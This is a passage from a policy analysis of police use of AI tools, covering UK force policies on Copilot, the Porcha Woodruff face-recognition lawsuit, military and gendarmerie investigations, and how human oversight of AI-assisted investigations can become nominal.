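The IOPC wrote to the National Police Chiefs' Council, urging chiefs to review their AI policies. Watson wants every force to have a policy with clear conditions of use, to remind staff of it regularly and to update it often. She also wants policies to fit daily police work, and training to cover how to use AI in practice as well as what the systems are. She advised forces to refer a case to the IOPC if they were unsure whether it was serious enough.

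The IOPC was then running two investigations into alleged gross misconduct involving AI, and knew of others that forces were handling or had completed themselves. One of the two is presumably the case of the Derbyshire detective accused of using AI for policy decisions. The IOPC says investigators in that case will examine the officer's use of Copilot from May 2025 to June 2026. Dorset Police, by contrast, found no disciplinary proceedings for misuse of AI between January 2023 and May 2026, which could mean that officers followed the rules or that nobody checked.

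Misconduct rules also apply to supervisors, but neither of the Derbyshire investigations is known to include a supervisor. Police have no close equivalent of command responsibility, the military doctrine under which commanders can be held responsible for their subordinates' crimes.

Watson's warning puts much of the responsibility on chiefs, but officers face more immediate risk. An officer who breaks a confusing policy may lose their career, while the chief who issued it has so far received only a letter. The IOPC is also investigating the former West Midlands chief constable over the football ban, but that investigation followed a national row, which a confusing policy alone is unlikely to cause. Victims may suffer too. Luck's *Police officers at risk of accidentally committing misconduct by using AI inappropriately* reports Watson's view that misuse of AI could make trials collapse.

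### What force policies allow

Officers' duties depend heavily on which force employs them. Kent Police (2026) has a detailed procedure for Microsoft Copilot, while Surrey Police and Sussex Police's *Artificial Intelligence Policy (Surrey and Sussex)* (2026) covers AI in general. Avon and Somerset Police's *Our use of Artificial Intelligence* is a short public statement, so the force's internal rules may be more detailed than the table suggests.

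| | Kent | Surrey and Sussex | Avon and Somerset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Briefings, timelines, and analysis of evidence for lines of enquiry | Work tasks that pass a decision flowchart; operational decisions only with sign-off | Productivity and internal processes |
| Banned documents | Statements and case papers that AI has written or reworded | Anything that may enter the criminal justice system, unless signed off | Evidential material |
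| Banned data | No general ban on case data | Personal, operational or sensitive data, unless signed off | Sensitive or restricted information |
| Checking | Users check all material before using, sharing or storing it | Staff need enough understanding and training to identify errors | Users verify outputs and apply professional judgement |
| Logging | Authorised staff can audit prompts | The forces keep a register of AI systems | Monitoring and audit, without details |
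| Named owner | Head of Corporate Services is the contact | Chief Digital and Information Officer sets policy; a board enforces it | "Clear ownership", but no named post |

Suppose the SIO in the staircase case gives Copilot ten witness statements and asks for a timeline to use in a team briefing. Kent expressly permits this. In Surrey or Sussex, the SIO would first need a data protection assessment and approval from the person responsible for the risk. An SIO who moved from Kent to Sussex could therefore commit misconduct by continuing to use Copilot as Kent allowed.

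The forces also disagree about whether what officers type into the software stays private. Kent tells officers that their prompts stay inside its secure computer system. Surrey and Sussex warn that information entered into tools like Copilot isn't confidential and could become public. They may have different versions or settings in mind, but an officer who has read both policies could reasonably be confused.

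Surrey and Sussex also tell users to disable chat history where they can, to keep their queries out of future training data. This protects privacy, but it could destroy the prompts a defence lawyer needs. Kent reminds officers to retain relevant AI material and list it for disclosure. But Copilot keeps chats available to users for only 60 days, so the SIO would have to save them long before a trial.

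Kent allows timelines on the grounds that they don't affect the evidential chain. The document itself doesn't, but an error in it can still affect the evidence. If a neighbour reports shouting without giving a time and Copilot puts it at ten o'clock, detectives may ask the next witness what happened at ten.

Officers may have little support in using AI tools. Greater Manchester Police's *Freedom of Information Request* (2026), a response from May, confirms that Copilot Chat was available across the force but that there was no specific AI training. The force held no data protection assessment for generative AI tools and no central record of their errors. It had not audited the tools separately, though it had included AI in wider reviews. When the requester asked for its rules, the force referred them to its published AI policy, which it says covers tools other than Copilot. An officer there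 who misused Copilot could reasonably argue that nobody had explained the rules.

### Porcha Woodruff's lawsuit

In the United States, people who believe police have wronged them often sue the officer as well as the city. Porcha Woodruff sued both after Detroit police arrested her for carjacking in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) shows that eight people had handled the case against her.

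The officer in charge, LaShauntia Oliver, requested a face recognition search of a petrol station video of a suspected accomplice. The search produced 73 candidates, and an investigator narrowed them to Woodruff. The court found no evidence of how he narrowed them. An analyst reviewed his choice and a manager confirmed it. Another detective put an eight-year-old photograph of Woodruff in a line-up, and the victim picked her. Oliver wrote the warrant request, a captain approved it, a prosecutor authorised it and a magistrate signed it.

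When Oliver saw Woodruff in custody, she realised immediately that police had the wrong woman. She testified that a superior told her not to question Woodruff too much, and that the magistrate told her only the prosecutor or a judge could dismiss the warrant. Woodruff left the detention centre at 7 p.m. and went to hospital, where staff treated her for contractions until about three in the morning. Oliver said she told the prosecutor later that morning, but the charges were not dropped for another 18 days.

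An American officer can usually claim qualified immunity, which protects her from paying damages unless she violated a constitutional right that was "clearly established" at the time. Showing that the right was clearly established normally requires an earlier case with similar facts. A city can't claim this immunity, but it isn't liable merely because it employs the officer. The person suing has to prove that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation.

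Judge Judith Levy dismissed Woodruff's claims against Oliver on 5 August 2025, mainly because Woodruff was arrested on a warrant. An arrest on a valid warrant is generally lawful unless the officer knowingly or recklessly misled the magistrate about something that mattered. Oliver had not told the magistrate that Woodruff's criminal record mentioned a tattoo on her upper arm, which Oliver had not seen on the woman in the video. Levy thought this omission may have been negligent, but found no proof that it was reckless and thought the discrepancy could have innocent explanations. Woodruff also argued that a fifteen-minute drive to her house would have cleared her. Levy replied that Oliver had no established duty to investigate further when she knew of no evidence of innocence.

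This gives officers a perverse incentive not to look for evidence that a match is wrong. They can be liable if they find strong evidence and hide it, but they are much safer from liability if they never look.

Levy didn't decide whether a face match followed by a line-up can justify a warrant. The ACLU had argued that it couldn't in this case, but Woodruff's lawyer declined to adopt the argument. Levy added in a footnote that Oliver would probably have had immunity anyway, because no earlier case had warned her that relying on the technology was unlawful. If judges dismiss cases for lack of a precedent without deciding the underlying question, courts will be slow to set one. The November 2026 ruling against police in Florence, Kentucky, may help, but a trial judge's decision doesn't bind other courts.

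The prosecutor and the magistrate faced little risk from a lawsuit, because American law gives them broader immunity for charging decisions and judicial acts. In England and Wales, the main sanctions for prosecutors' mistakes are that judges can exclude evidence or stop a trial, and the Court of Appeal can quash a conviction. The review of convictions in the Derbyshire case may lead to appeals.

Woodruff's suit never tested Detroit's liability because she and the city agreed in November 2024 to remove the city from the case. Her lawyer said the city offered to settle before the ruling but the two sides didn't agree, according to White's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police*. He planned to appeal. Michael Oliver, whom Detroit police also wrongly arrested after a face search, had sued too. The city argued that he hadn't proved a harmful policy or custom,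 but it withdrew its request for judgment and settled in 2024, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit*.

Settlements seem to have changed police practice more than court judgments have. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* (2026) reports that Detroit police ran 100 searches in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. The new rules in the Williams settlement of June 2024 probably explain part of the fall, though searches had already dropped from 136 in 2021 to 100 in 2023. One of the nine searches in 2025 produced a possible suspect. Detroit police may now be missing some criminals they would once have found, but the figures can't show how many.

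### What vendors leave to the police

Angela Lipps is suing the city for damages and the detective personally for punitive damages over her arrest in the Fargo bank case. She did not name Clearview AI, which supplied the search, as a defendant. According to Biometric Update, her complaint cites disclaimers in which vendors tell police not to rely on a result and to corroborate it with other evidence. Vendors thus leave the checking to police, and a plaintiff can use their warnings as evidence against an officer who didn't check.

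Such warnings are a weak safeguard for suspects. The ACLU of Maryland found that police had received one in most known wrongful arrests after a face search. The warnings probably do more to protect the vendor, which can add them at almost no cost.

They also cover only part of the necessary checking. In *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)*, the Home Office separates accountability for an AI system's performance from accountability for how police use its output. A detective can check the messages a tool finds, but not how many it misses or whether it handles one language worse than another. The vendor can test for both, and the force can refuse to buy the product without seeing the results.

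Surrey Police and Sussex Police have a policy that requires staff who buy AI to ask the supplier whether it has tested the system extensively, including for bias. Under the policy, the forces and the supplier should also agree on who will monitor the tool, how much the supplier will reveal about its design, and whether the forces can request changes. But the forces accept that they are ultimately responsible for the outputs.

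A stronger contract could require the vendor to report faults it discovers later and to keep old versions available for experts. Under such a contract, the force would have learned of the transcription fault behind the neighbour's statement. An arrested man would generally have to rely on the force to enforce these terms, because the contract is between the force and the vendor.

### Elish's argument

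The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the nearest human often takes the blame when an automated system fails, even if that person had little control over it. She calls the human operator a "moral crumple zone" because taking the blame protects the system and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

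One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the crew suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, with little practice at it. They made serious mistakes. Elish argues that public accounts concentrated on those mistakes and paid less attention to how automation had left the pilots unprepared.

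The ninety-second approval fits her argument fairly well. The detective didn't choose the software, set its thresholds or decide how many cases she had that day. But her name is on the approval, so an inquiry would find her first. If her force kept no record of AI errors, she would also struggle to show that colleagues had made the same mistake.

The police cases fit this pattern less neatly. In the West Midlands, the chief constable lost his position over an AI search that somebody else had run. In Woodruff's case, Levy held nobody liable, including Oliver. If the allegations in Derbyshire are true, the detective chose what to type and ignored the force's conditions, so he or she had much more control than the Air France crew had over their sensors.

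A strong reply to Elish is that holding an officer personally answerable is a safeguard. Liberty, the British civil liberties group, argues that "decisions must rest with a human and so must liability", because an AI system can't be held accountable for its errors. Sampson, a former UK biometrics commissioner, argues in *AI is coming to policing* that if technology amplifies police power, police accountability has to cover the technology too. An officer who could escape blame by pointing to the software would have less reason to check the evidence behind a name it produced. The West Fargo detectives, who had the same match as Fargo but charged nobody, show that an officer's judgement can stop a bad arrest.

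This is a good reason to keep officers answerable for what they could have checked, but a weaker reason to blame them for errors they could not have detected, such as a search tool's failure to show them relevant messages. The threat of punishment can't make a detective notice such errors, and it may make her less willing to admit that she used AI. The force would then lose the records it needs to find the fault.

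The force can be held responsible for its tools without reducing the officer's responsibility, because both can be fully at fault for the same arrest. Liberty's principle requires a responsible human, and that could be the chief officer who bought the software as well as the detective who used it. Unlike detectives, chiefs also have the authority to restrict what the force's software does. Greater Manchester is trialling an assistant that searches a library of police guidance and gives no answer if it can't find one there. A similar restriction might have prevented the invented West Ham match.

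Oliver was in a similar position after the arrest. The prospect of paying damages might have made her look harder at the tattoo or visit Woodruff's house before she asked for a warrant. But it would have done little once Woodruff was in custody, when Oliver already knew about the mistake and needed a prosecutor or judge to correct it.

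## Military police and gendarmerie investigations

Military police, military criminal investigators and gendarmes do different jobs. Military police mainly guard bases, control traffic and patrol. Military criminal investigative organisations investigate serious crime in the armed forces, such as a rape in a barracks. Gendarmeries have military status but mostly police civilians, investigating crimes such as a burglary in a French village, so their use of AI affects the public much as a civilian detective's does.

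GAO's *Criminal Investigators* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit office, covers four military investigative organisations: the Army's Criminal Investigation Division (CID), the Naval Criminal Investigative Service (NCIS), the Air Force Office of Special Investigations and the Coast Guard Investigative Service. In fiscal year 2024, most investigators in the Army, Air Force and Coast Guard organisations were military personnel, while almost all at NCIS were civilians.

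### Rank, rotation, secrecy and military courts

In a US Army Criminal Investigation Division (CID) case, the human lead is a CID agent, perhaps a warrant officer, and one of the suspects may be a colonel. CID has its own chain of command, which runs to the Under Secretary of the Army, so the colonel shouldn't be able to give the agent orders about the case.

But CID's duties also include warning commanders about threats. If software flags a soldier as dangerous, his commander might restrict his access to weapons long before anyone has enough evidence to arrest him. Army rules refer to giving commanders "validated criminal intelligence", so an agent should check such an alert before passing it on. Otherwise, a mistaken alert could harm the soldier's career without a court ever examining it.

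Military investigators also change posts often. After the murder of Specialist Vanessa Guillén, the Secretary of the Army appointed the Fort Hood Independent Review Committee (2020), which examined the CID office at her base in Texas. Most agents left after about 26 months. Sex crime cases there took an average of 215 days from opening to referral to a commander. If agents received new cases at an even rate throughout their posting, they would leave before referral in about 27% of their cases. Supervisors could lower that share by not assigning new cases to agents who were about to leave, but including the time until trial would raise it. The head of the office transferred during the Guillén investigation.

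An incoming lead has to learn the case quickly and may be tempted to rely on an AI summary. The outgoing lead is best able to notice what the summary omits. In the barracks case, the first lead may remember a soldier next door saying that the dead man had been unsteady for weeks. If the summary leaves this out, the new lead may never ask whether the death was an accident. The two leads could prevent this by reading the summary together before the handover. A good decision log would also help, and the Royal Military Police log that the Afghanistan inquiry published is a useful model.

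Secrecy makes some AI tools harder to use. According to AFCEA, the FBI's chief AI officer has warned that a commercial product may not let the user choose whether it connects to the internet. For military investigators, even a question can be sensitive. Asking a chatbot how a particular radar part might have gone missing could show an adversary what investigators don't know.

Classified evidence can also make an AI tool's output harder to check. An American military judge can let prosecutors give the defence a summary of a classified document instead of the document. If software wrote that summary, the defence lawyer couldn't compare it with the original, so someone with clearance would have to check it.

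CID gives its findings to the responsible command or to a federal prosecutor, and a case may end in a court-martial, a military trial. Technical evidence can help both sides there, as it did in an NCIS case about a 2020 fire aboard the warship USS Bonhomme Richard. Specialists built a 3D model of the area from laser scans. According to *NCIS Forensic Consultants Crack the Toughest Cases with Advanced Technology, Creativity*, an article from DVIDS, the US military's media service, prosecution and defence both used the model to test a key witness's account, and it showed that a wall would have blocked his view. The scanner isn't an AI tool, and anyone with access to the ship could have checked the wall. An AI system's conclusion would be harder to test, but giving both sides the same material to examine would be a good first step.

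### What American military investigators use

Public evidence about AI in American military investigations is limited. It consists mainly of officials' remarks at conferences, a request to vendors and an Army press article, none of which includes accuracy figures.

NCIS has been the most open about its caution. Gregory Scovel, its deputy director of operations, said on 13 May 2025 that the agency was "not yet ready to unleash an agentic AI tool into" its law enforcement data (Alder, 2025, *NCIS, FBI officials see promise in artificial intelligence use cases*, FedScoop). NCIS was also cautious about other AI tools. A month earlier, another official, Richard Dunwoodie, said "we are not there yet" about giving investigators any AI tool with access to real investigative data, according to AFCEA's *Federal Law Enforcement’s Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

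Both remarks are about 18 months old, so NCIS may have changed its position. They also don't rule out that it used machine learning, since Dunwoodie said it had worked with large data sets in this way for some time without calling it AI. He also said that agents' desire to write reports with commercial chatbots "is an issue", partly because their queries could reveal gaps in the agency's knowledge. NCIS's official caution may therefore not have reflected what individual agents did.

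NCIS also learned from the failure of its own version of ChatGPT, which it built mainly to make its personnel work more efficient and kept away from law enforcement data. "It didn't work at all," Scovel told the audience, according to FedScoop. He blamed a hasty release without a test group and poor communication with users. The failure caused frustration in a personnel office, but a similar one in a murder investigation could have led to a suspect's wrongful detention. NCIS has since set up a group to test new technology before anyone else gets it.

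The NCIS use of AI that comes closest to investigation involves the Navy's suppliers. A tool flags anomalies for intelligence analysts, and NCIS can then use its investigative powers to look into them. Scovel said this work was still at an early stage.

In November 2026, Army CID asked vendors about software to monitor the darknet and messaging platforms such as Signal, Telegram and Discord. Harper (2026), in *Army CID looking for new commercial software tools to monitor darknet*, reports that the software should flag early signs of "mobilization to violence" against soldiers or bases, interpret slang and symbols that keyword searches miss, and combine each person's anonymous accounts into a single profile. CID also asked how human analysts would validate the alerts. The request is market research, with replies due in December, and CID has not announced a system.

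Very few people who post online are planning an attack, so most of the alerts from monitoring software may be false. In a hypothetical example, the software monitors 500,000 accounts, 50 of which belong to people planning violence. It flags 90% of those 50 accounts and 1% of the rest. Analysts would receive about 5,045 alerts, only 45 of them correct. At an hour per alert, one analyst would need about 630 eight-hour days to check them all. After a hundred false alarms, an analyst may also dismiss the next alert too quickly.

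Errors in merging accounts could be even harder to catch. If the software attaches a stranger's threats to a soldier's account, an analyst who checks the threats will find that they are real. To catch the error, she would also have to check why the software linked them to the soldier.

The US Army Reserve's MP Sentinel-Video RAG is a prototype for military police to search checkpoint and site-surveillance footage, not a criminal investigation system. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the same general method used in detectives' phone search tools. *75th USARIC pioneers AI solutions for OSJ 26* (Yates, 2026), an Army press article, describes a five-day development sprint by four soldiers and a briefing to military-police generals at Camp Shelby, Mississippi, on 15 June 2026.

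The project's leader, Lieutenant Colonel Jason Kim, said the presentation had "completely validated our hypothesis" that technical soldiers and the people who use their tools should build them together. A successful briefing may support that, but it can't show how often the tool finds the right footage. Yates gives no test results or date for putting the tool into service. If the footage later became evidence of a theft from the base, CID would need the original recording, including the hours the tool didn't return.

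### Inexperienced investigators

The Fort Hood review gives reason to worry about using such tools in an inexperienced office. In fiscal year 2019, 58 of the 63 enlisted agents assigned to the CID office were apprentices, fresh from a 16-week course and not yet accredited to investigate alone. When the committee visited in 2020, only three of the 35 agents working cases had more than two years of investigative experience. If those three had reviewed everyone else's AI outputs, each would have supervised ten or eleven colleagues in addition to working their own cases.

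The office's managers were experienced, but administration and their own caseloads left them little time for mentoring. They reported to battalion leaders with minimal law enforcement experience. A superior might therefore have signed an AI-assisted warrant request without scrutinizing it much.

The review did not discuss AI, so applying it to these tools is an inference. The face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues gives that inference some support, because people deferred mainly when unsure, as new agents probably often are. But replacing every apprentice with a veteran wouldn't solve the problem, since experience didn't make the Australian passport staff better at checking faces.

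Sources inside and outside CID told the Fort Hood Independent Review Committee that investigations were "checklist driven" and focused more on completing the file than on pursuing the lines of enquiry most likely to solve the case. AI could make this worse, because software can quickly produce a file that looks complete. Apprentices also had great difficulty explaining the probable cause for search warrants. A drafting tool could improve their wording without improving the underlying facts. In the Guillén case, incorrect information twice led to fruitless searches, and fluent writing would have made that information more convincing.

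AI could also help, but a search tool would not have solved the worst problem, which was that agents often hadn't collected the evidence. In one overdose death in 2020, the file contained no interviews, no crime scene investigation and no apparent attempt to find the supplier. Software that suggests next steps, like the system in Maharashtra, could have reminded an apprentice to take these steps, but the apprentice would still have needed to notice what was unusual about the case.

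In one NCIS death investigation, investigators found a body in a courtyard between tall barracks buildings, with blood in several places and no wounds consistent with a long fall. It looked like a murder. A forensic consultant then flew a drone over a nearby roof and found a sledgehammer, a 27-foot skid mark and footprints that matched the dead person's shoes. NCIS concluded from this evidence and the autopsy results that the death was an accidental fall. Software that summarised the file before the drone flight would probably have made a good case for murder, because the file did not yet include the best evidence of an accident.

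The Army has changed CID since the review. According to the U.S. Army's page on its response, *Report of the Fort Hood Independent Review Committee*, the Army had addressed all 70 recommendations by October 2022. CID hired only civilians as new criminal investigators in fiscal year 2024 and plans to hire mainly civilians for that work, which should reduce rotation. The Fort Hood figures therefore warn of what can happen rather than describe CID today.

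Training remains a weakness. In 2025 GAO found that none of the four organisations had clear guidance for tracking all of its investigators' training or had evaluated whether its training programme as a whole worked. Some records relied on investigators to enter their own courses. A supervisor who wanted to assign AI outputs to someone trained in digital evidence might not be able to find out who had that training.

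Supervised on-the-job training also varied, from nine weeks at NCIS to 64 at the Air Force organisation. It was unclear which Defense Department office should oversee investigative training. The departments accepted GAO's recommendations, including one to settle that question. Until they do, if investigators are required to train in AI tools, there could easily be nobody checking whether they have.

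### BriefCam and the French gendarmerie

In France, the gendarmerie's chain of command can work as a form of oversight. On 14 November 2023, the investigative outlet Disclose alleged that the French national police had secretly used facial recognition software from the Israeli company BriefCam since 2015. *Usage de logiciels d’analyse vidéo par les services de la police* (Cornet and Baudry, 2024), written for the government, examined the use of video-analysis software by both the police and the gendarmerie.

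The gendarmerie's national directorate suspended BriefCam on 17 November, three days after the report, and then uninstalled it until the legal basis was firmer, according to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. A national force can stop a tool everywhere with one order, whereas the head of PoliceAI in England and Wales could only urge separate forces to pause theirs. But the gendarmerie acted after journalists had reported the problem, so its speed is little evidence that its own checks would have found it.

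The data protection regulator, CNIL (2024), began inspections that December and found no real-time use of AI-equipped cameras by the police or gendarmerie. It accepted that investigators could analyse recorded footage in judicial investigations, provided they followed the code of criminal procedure and declared the use to the regulator. CNIL's *Décision MED-2024-150 du 15 novembre 2024* (2024) nevertheless gave the interior ministry formal notice to comply with the law. The inspections that led to the decision included a visit to the gendarmerie's central criminal intelligence service.

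The government had argued that BriefCam's use met the legal requirements because the regulator had acknowledged receipt of a compliance undertaking in December 2023. Acknowledging receipt does not imply approval. The formal notice followed 11 months later, although it may have concerned earlier use or other software.

A gendarme leading an investigation can hardly settle such a dispute alone, and a superior's order to use the software wouldn't make the search lawful. But French investigators also work under a prosecutor or an investigating judge, who is outside the military chain of command. The gendarme could ask the prosecutor or judge to approve the search before running it, and record the answer in the case file.

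## How the human lead becomes a liaison in name only

A gendarme who asks a judge to approve a search is still running the investigation, because he decided the search was worth making. A nominal lead, by contrast, keeps the title and the responsibility but mainly passes requests and outputs between an AI system and other people. This change can happen without anyone ordering it, in four stages that each save time but reduce the lead's power over the case. A team can be at different stages for different tasks on the same day, and it doesn't have to move on to the next stage.

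### The lead asks and the tool searches

At this stage the lead still chooses the question but is less likely to discover a new one by reading the material. A detective who reads a dead man's messages to learn about a quarrel may find one to his sister about dizzy spells and start to wonder whether he fell. A search for threats is unlikely to return that message, and nobody will search for dizziness without first thinking of it.

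Detectives in Akron and Oklahoma City already search jail calls this way. Lauren Cunningham, the Oklahoma City detective who tested Longeye, told The Washington Post in a report carried by The Indiana Lawyer that she liked an AI that "understood that its sole job was to be a fact finder". The description is fair as long as somebody remembers that the software mostly finds facts people ask for. A team can reduce what it misses by having somebody read part of the phone's contents with no question in mind.

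### The tool ranks and the lead reads the top

Next, the lead stops seeing the raw material, which can be deliberate and for a good reason. Forensic Capability Network's *Quality Matters hits 100th edition* (2024) describes a British test of a model that looked for abusive messages in cases of violence against women and girls. The model found three aggressive phrases among 456 messages in just over a minute, about 21 times as fast as an average investigator. The researchers had trained it to ignore irrelevant messages, partly to protect victims' privacy. A woman who hands over her phone to report an abusive partner may well prefer that no officer reads her messages to her mother.

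Even if SIOs never read the raw material themselves, they can ask the detective who read it what else she noticed, and she may mention the dizzy spells without being asked. But a passage that software ranked 4,000th stays at that rank. The change is bigger in a small American department, where the case detective either read the messages personally or left them unread.

Emarat Al Youm's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يعيد تشكيل عمل محققي الشرطة* (2026), which relays Axios' reporting, says that Closure lets new detectives in Anchorage absorb decades-old cold case files in hours instead of weeks. Without it, the department might not reopen some of these cases. But a case can go cold because the first detectives dismissed something important as trivial, and a new detective who reads only the top of a ranked list could easily miss it too.

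### The tool proposes the next step

In the third stage the software suggests hypotheses, suspects or tasks, as Closure does in Anchorage and MahaCrimeOS AI does in Maharashtra. The practice is spreading. Cellebrite, a company best known for software that extracts data from phones, put an agentic product called Genesis on general sale in June 2026. Ramot, who works for Cellebrite, writes in *The New Age Of Investigations* that more than 800 users in 300 agencies had already run it on active cases. That is an average of fewer than three users per agency, which suggests that most agencies were trying it out.

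He also writes that investigators stay in control, because Genesis shows where each finding comes from. This lets a detective check a finding, but not control what the software looked for. Innefu Labs, an Indian vendor, describes a much cruder way of choosing where to look. Its co-founder told NDTV's *How Law Enforcement Is Using AI To Solve Crimes* that AI can narrow the suspects from 20 million people to 600,000 or 700,000 repeat offenders. This filter would exclude a first-time burglar before any detective considered him.

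The lead may lose the habit of forming rival hypotheses. An SIO can still consider a fall when the software suggests a burglar and a brother, but a ready-made list makes this feel less necessary. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) offers some evidence for this. It cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public made simulated bail and sentencing decisions. When they saw a computer's risk score, they gave risk more weight relative to other considerations, and people can do this without realising it. Choosing a line of enquiry is a different task from sentencing, so the effect on detectives may be weaker or stronger.

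### The lead passes on requests and results

In the projected last stage, the software follows up its own suggestions, while the lead forwards requests to it and presents the results. Philip Lukens, a former police chief in Nebraska, describes a full suite of such tools in Police1's *Turning data into decisions*, including one that prioritizes unassigned cases. He writes that no single agency has implemented the whole suite, and his version still has an investigator review every output.

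Vendors sell software for some parts of an investigation. Cellebrite announced in August 2026 that its Deep Investigator feature automatically suggests additional lines of enquiry. The company said it expected to add more agentic functions within months. Truleo already offers software that questions neighbours and picks out the most promising answers.

At this stage, the SIO risks losing the power to stop the work. An early user quoted by Cellebrite said that after a terrorist attack Genesis generated leads at a rate they would otherwise have expected from dozens of people. One SIO would then have to decide what to do with all those leads. In Surrey and Sussex, the SIO also has to record why the team isn't pursuing a line. Suppose the software proposes 60 lines in a morning, and the SIO needs ten minutes to consider and log each rejection. Rejecting them all would take ten hours, but forwarding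 them to the team, or back to the software, would take a few clicks. The results would then lead to further lines, and the SIO might never find time to record that the man probably fell and stop the work.

An SIO could prevent this by requiring a written reason before the software or the team starts on any suggestion. No work would then begin unless the SIO acted, and the SIO would spend time only on the promising lines.

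### Eighty hours of checking

Leads would be less likely to drift through these stages if they read the source material in some of the time that AI saves. The best-known example is a kidnapping case in which software reviewed 800 hours of footage in three hours. Sarah Jones, the policing minister, cited the case at PoliceAI's launch, in a speech the Home Office published. The figure covers only the footage review.

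The software saved 797 hours. If detectives had then watched a tenth of the footage themselves, that would have taken 80 hours, or ten working days for one person, and the force would still have saved 717 hours.

The team would have to choose the 80 hours carefully. If the software missed five important moments, a random tenth of the footage would have about a 41% chance of including at least one of them. But if the 800 hours came from 20 cameras that each recorded for 40 hours, the team could instead watch the four hours around the abduction on all 20 cameras, and would probably learn much more.

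Checking takes such a small share of the time saved only if detectives would otherwise have watched all 800 hours. If they would have picked only 100 hours to watch, the software saved 97 hours and the check would take 80 of them. The force would still save 17 hours, and software would have gone through all 800, but an overworked SIO would hardly notice the saving.

Whether software saves enough time to cover the checking also depends on the task. If it cuts a ten-hour job to eight, rereading a tenth of the material at the original speed takes an hour, which is half of the saving. In the Manchester trial, AI-drafted police reports saved no meaningful time, so officers had no saved hours to spend on checking.

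The government has also promised the saved time to other work. Jones equated the six million hours the government expects AI to free each year with 3,000 full-time officers. If forces spent the same share of their savings on checking as in the kidnapping example, checking would take about 600,000 hours a year, or 300 officers. This is a rough guide, since much of the saving would come from jobs such as redaction. Promising 2,700 officers and a budget for checking would have been more cautious and probably more useful.

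Jones also told the launch audience that "AI models will always hallucinate" and that it was their job to make sure people caught mistakes. That work takes hours too, and she didn't set any aside for it in her speech.

### Time for interviews and judgement

Many police leaders see the change differently. They think detectives have wasted years watching empty car parks and typing up schedules, and that software frees them for the parts of the job that need a person. Alex Murray, the head of PoliceAI, says in *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* that officers will spend less time on bureaucracy and more on fighting crime and helping victims and witnesses. According to Emarat Al Youm, Anchorage's police chief says his department sets some cases aside because it lacks the people to work on them. The families in those cases might be better off with a nominal lead than with none.

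There is decent evidence that the tools reduce work. Cunningham saved hours on jail calls, and Ashish Singh Thakur took on extra cases in Maharashtra. Sangita Gawande, who investigates cybercrime in the same district as Thakur, told Lim that she used to have no time for some cases and couldn't answer her boss's questions about them. She now has time to look at each one.

It is less clear whether detectives spend the saved time on interviews and judgement. Thakur used his to take on more cases, so each now gets about four days instead of a month. Gawande's work in the unit has also grown, from two or three cases a month when she started to about 200. If she handled them all in 160 working hours, each would get 48 minutes, which leaves little time for reflection.

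In Britain, Jones spoke of redeploying officers from desks to the front line, and the launch announcement said the 3,000 would go back to communities. IBTimes UK's *PoliceAI* reports that this figure comes from internal estimates of how long officers spend on administrative and investigative processing. Patrol time is valuable, but it doesn't help an SIO check a summary. Ryan Wain of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, welcomed the centre, saying "no one joins the force to fill out forms or spend hours reviewing evidence". Most detectives would sympathise, but reviewing evidence is a large part of how a lead comes to know a case, so treating it as paperwork is risky.

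Interviews may not stay with detectives either. Truleo's product questions neighbours, and it also lets patrol officers at a car accident send witnesses to a phone line where AI takes their statements. This frees the officer to manage the scene, which may be the right priority after a crash. But it automates interviewing, which other tools are supposed to give officers more time to do.

Evidence that AI helps police solve more crimes is weaker still. Police1's *Unleashing the “superhuman” investigator*, a page sponsored by the software company Veritone, says AI increases clearance rates but gives no figures. A clearance rate is the share of recorded crimes that police count as solved, which for American departments usually means they have charged somebody and sent the case for prosecution. Angela Lipps's arrest could therefore have counted as a success until prosecutors dropped the case.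 Clearance rates would be a poor test of these tools unless researchers also followed the cases to the end.

### Losing the skill to check

Reading dull material also teaches detectives what matters. Someone who has read thousands of messages between drug dealers knows their slang and how ordinary most of their conversations are. If software does the reading, experienced detectives may lose this skill and new ones may never learn it.

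The classic argument, which Green recounts, comes from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work outside policing on the "ironies of automation". Organisations automate the parts of a job that machines do better, then ask people to supervise the machines. The remaining work is harder than the original job, and people get less of the practice they need to do it. The Air France pilots in Elish's account are a tragic example.

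The comparison between pilots and detectives has limits. Pilots have seconds to react, but an SIO usually has days and can ask a colleague for help. Flying by hand is also a physical skill, which may fade differently from judgement about people. One crash doesn't show how quickly a skill declines, and investigators haven't used the current tools long enough for anyone to know what ten years of use would do. Practice doesn't guarantee skill, as the Australian passport staff showed.

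A more immediate concern is that some people never acquire the skill. James Middleton of Sensity AI, a Dutch company that works with police in several Indian states, told NDTV that ordinary officers now do digital investigations that forensic specialists once did. He said they need tools that are "intuitive and very easy to use" without the years of study that analysts put in. This gives more people access to useful technology, but it also leaves the checking to people who know less about how the technology can go wrong.

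Most detectives in current trials learned the job without AI, and may notice that a summary feels wrong for reasons they can't easily explain. Their successors might accept the same summary, so these trials may make human oversight look better than it will later be. A force could preserve some of this skill by having every new detective read all the messages on a lightly used phone from a closed case and compare their findings with the tool's. Reading 5,000 messages at ten seconds each would take about 14 hours.

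### Green's argument

Green argues that rules requiring a human lead to approve the software's output can make these problems worse. He surveyed 41 laws, policies and other documents from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasise the human decision-maker's discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

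He argues first that people are generally bad at the supervision these policies require, as the deference experiments suggest. Police in London, for example, thought a live facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. Second, he argues that the policies make it easier to adopt a tool nobody should trust, because they are based on the assumption that supervision works. A force that would never let software choose suspects alone may accept the same software once a detective has to click "approve". If the detective can't catch the software's errors, the approval step makes everyone more comfortable but changes little else.

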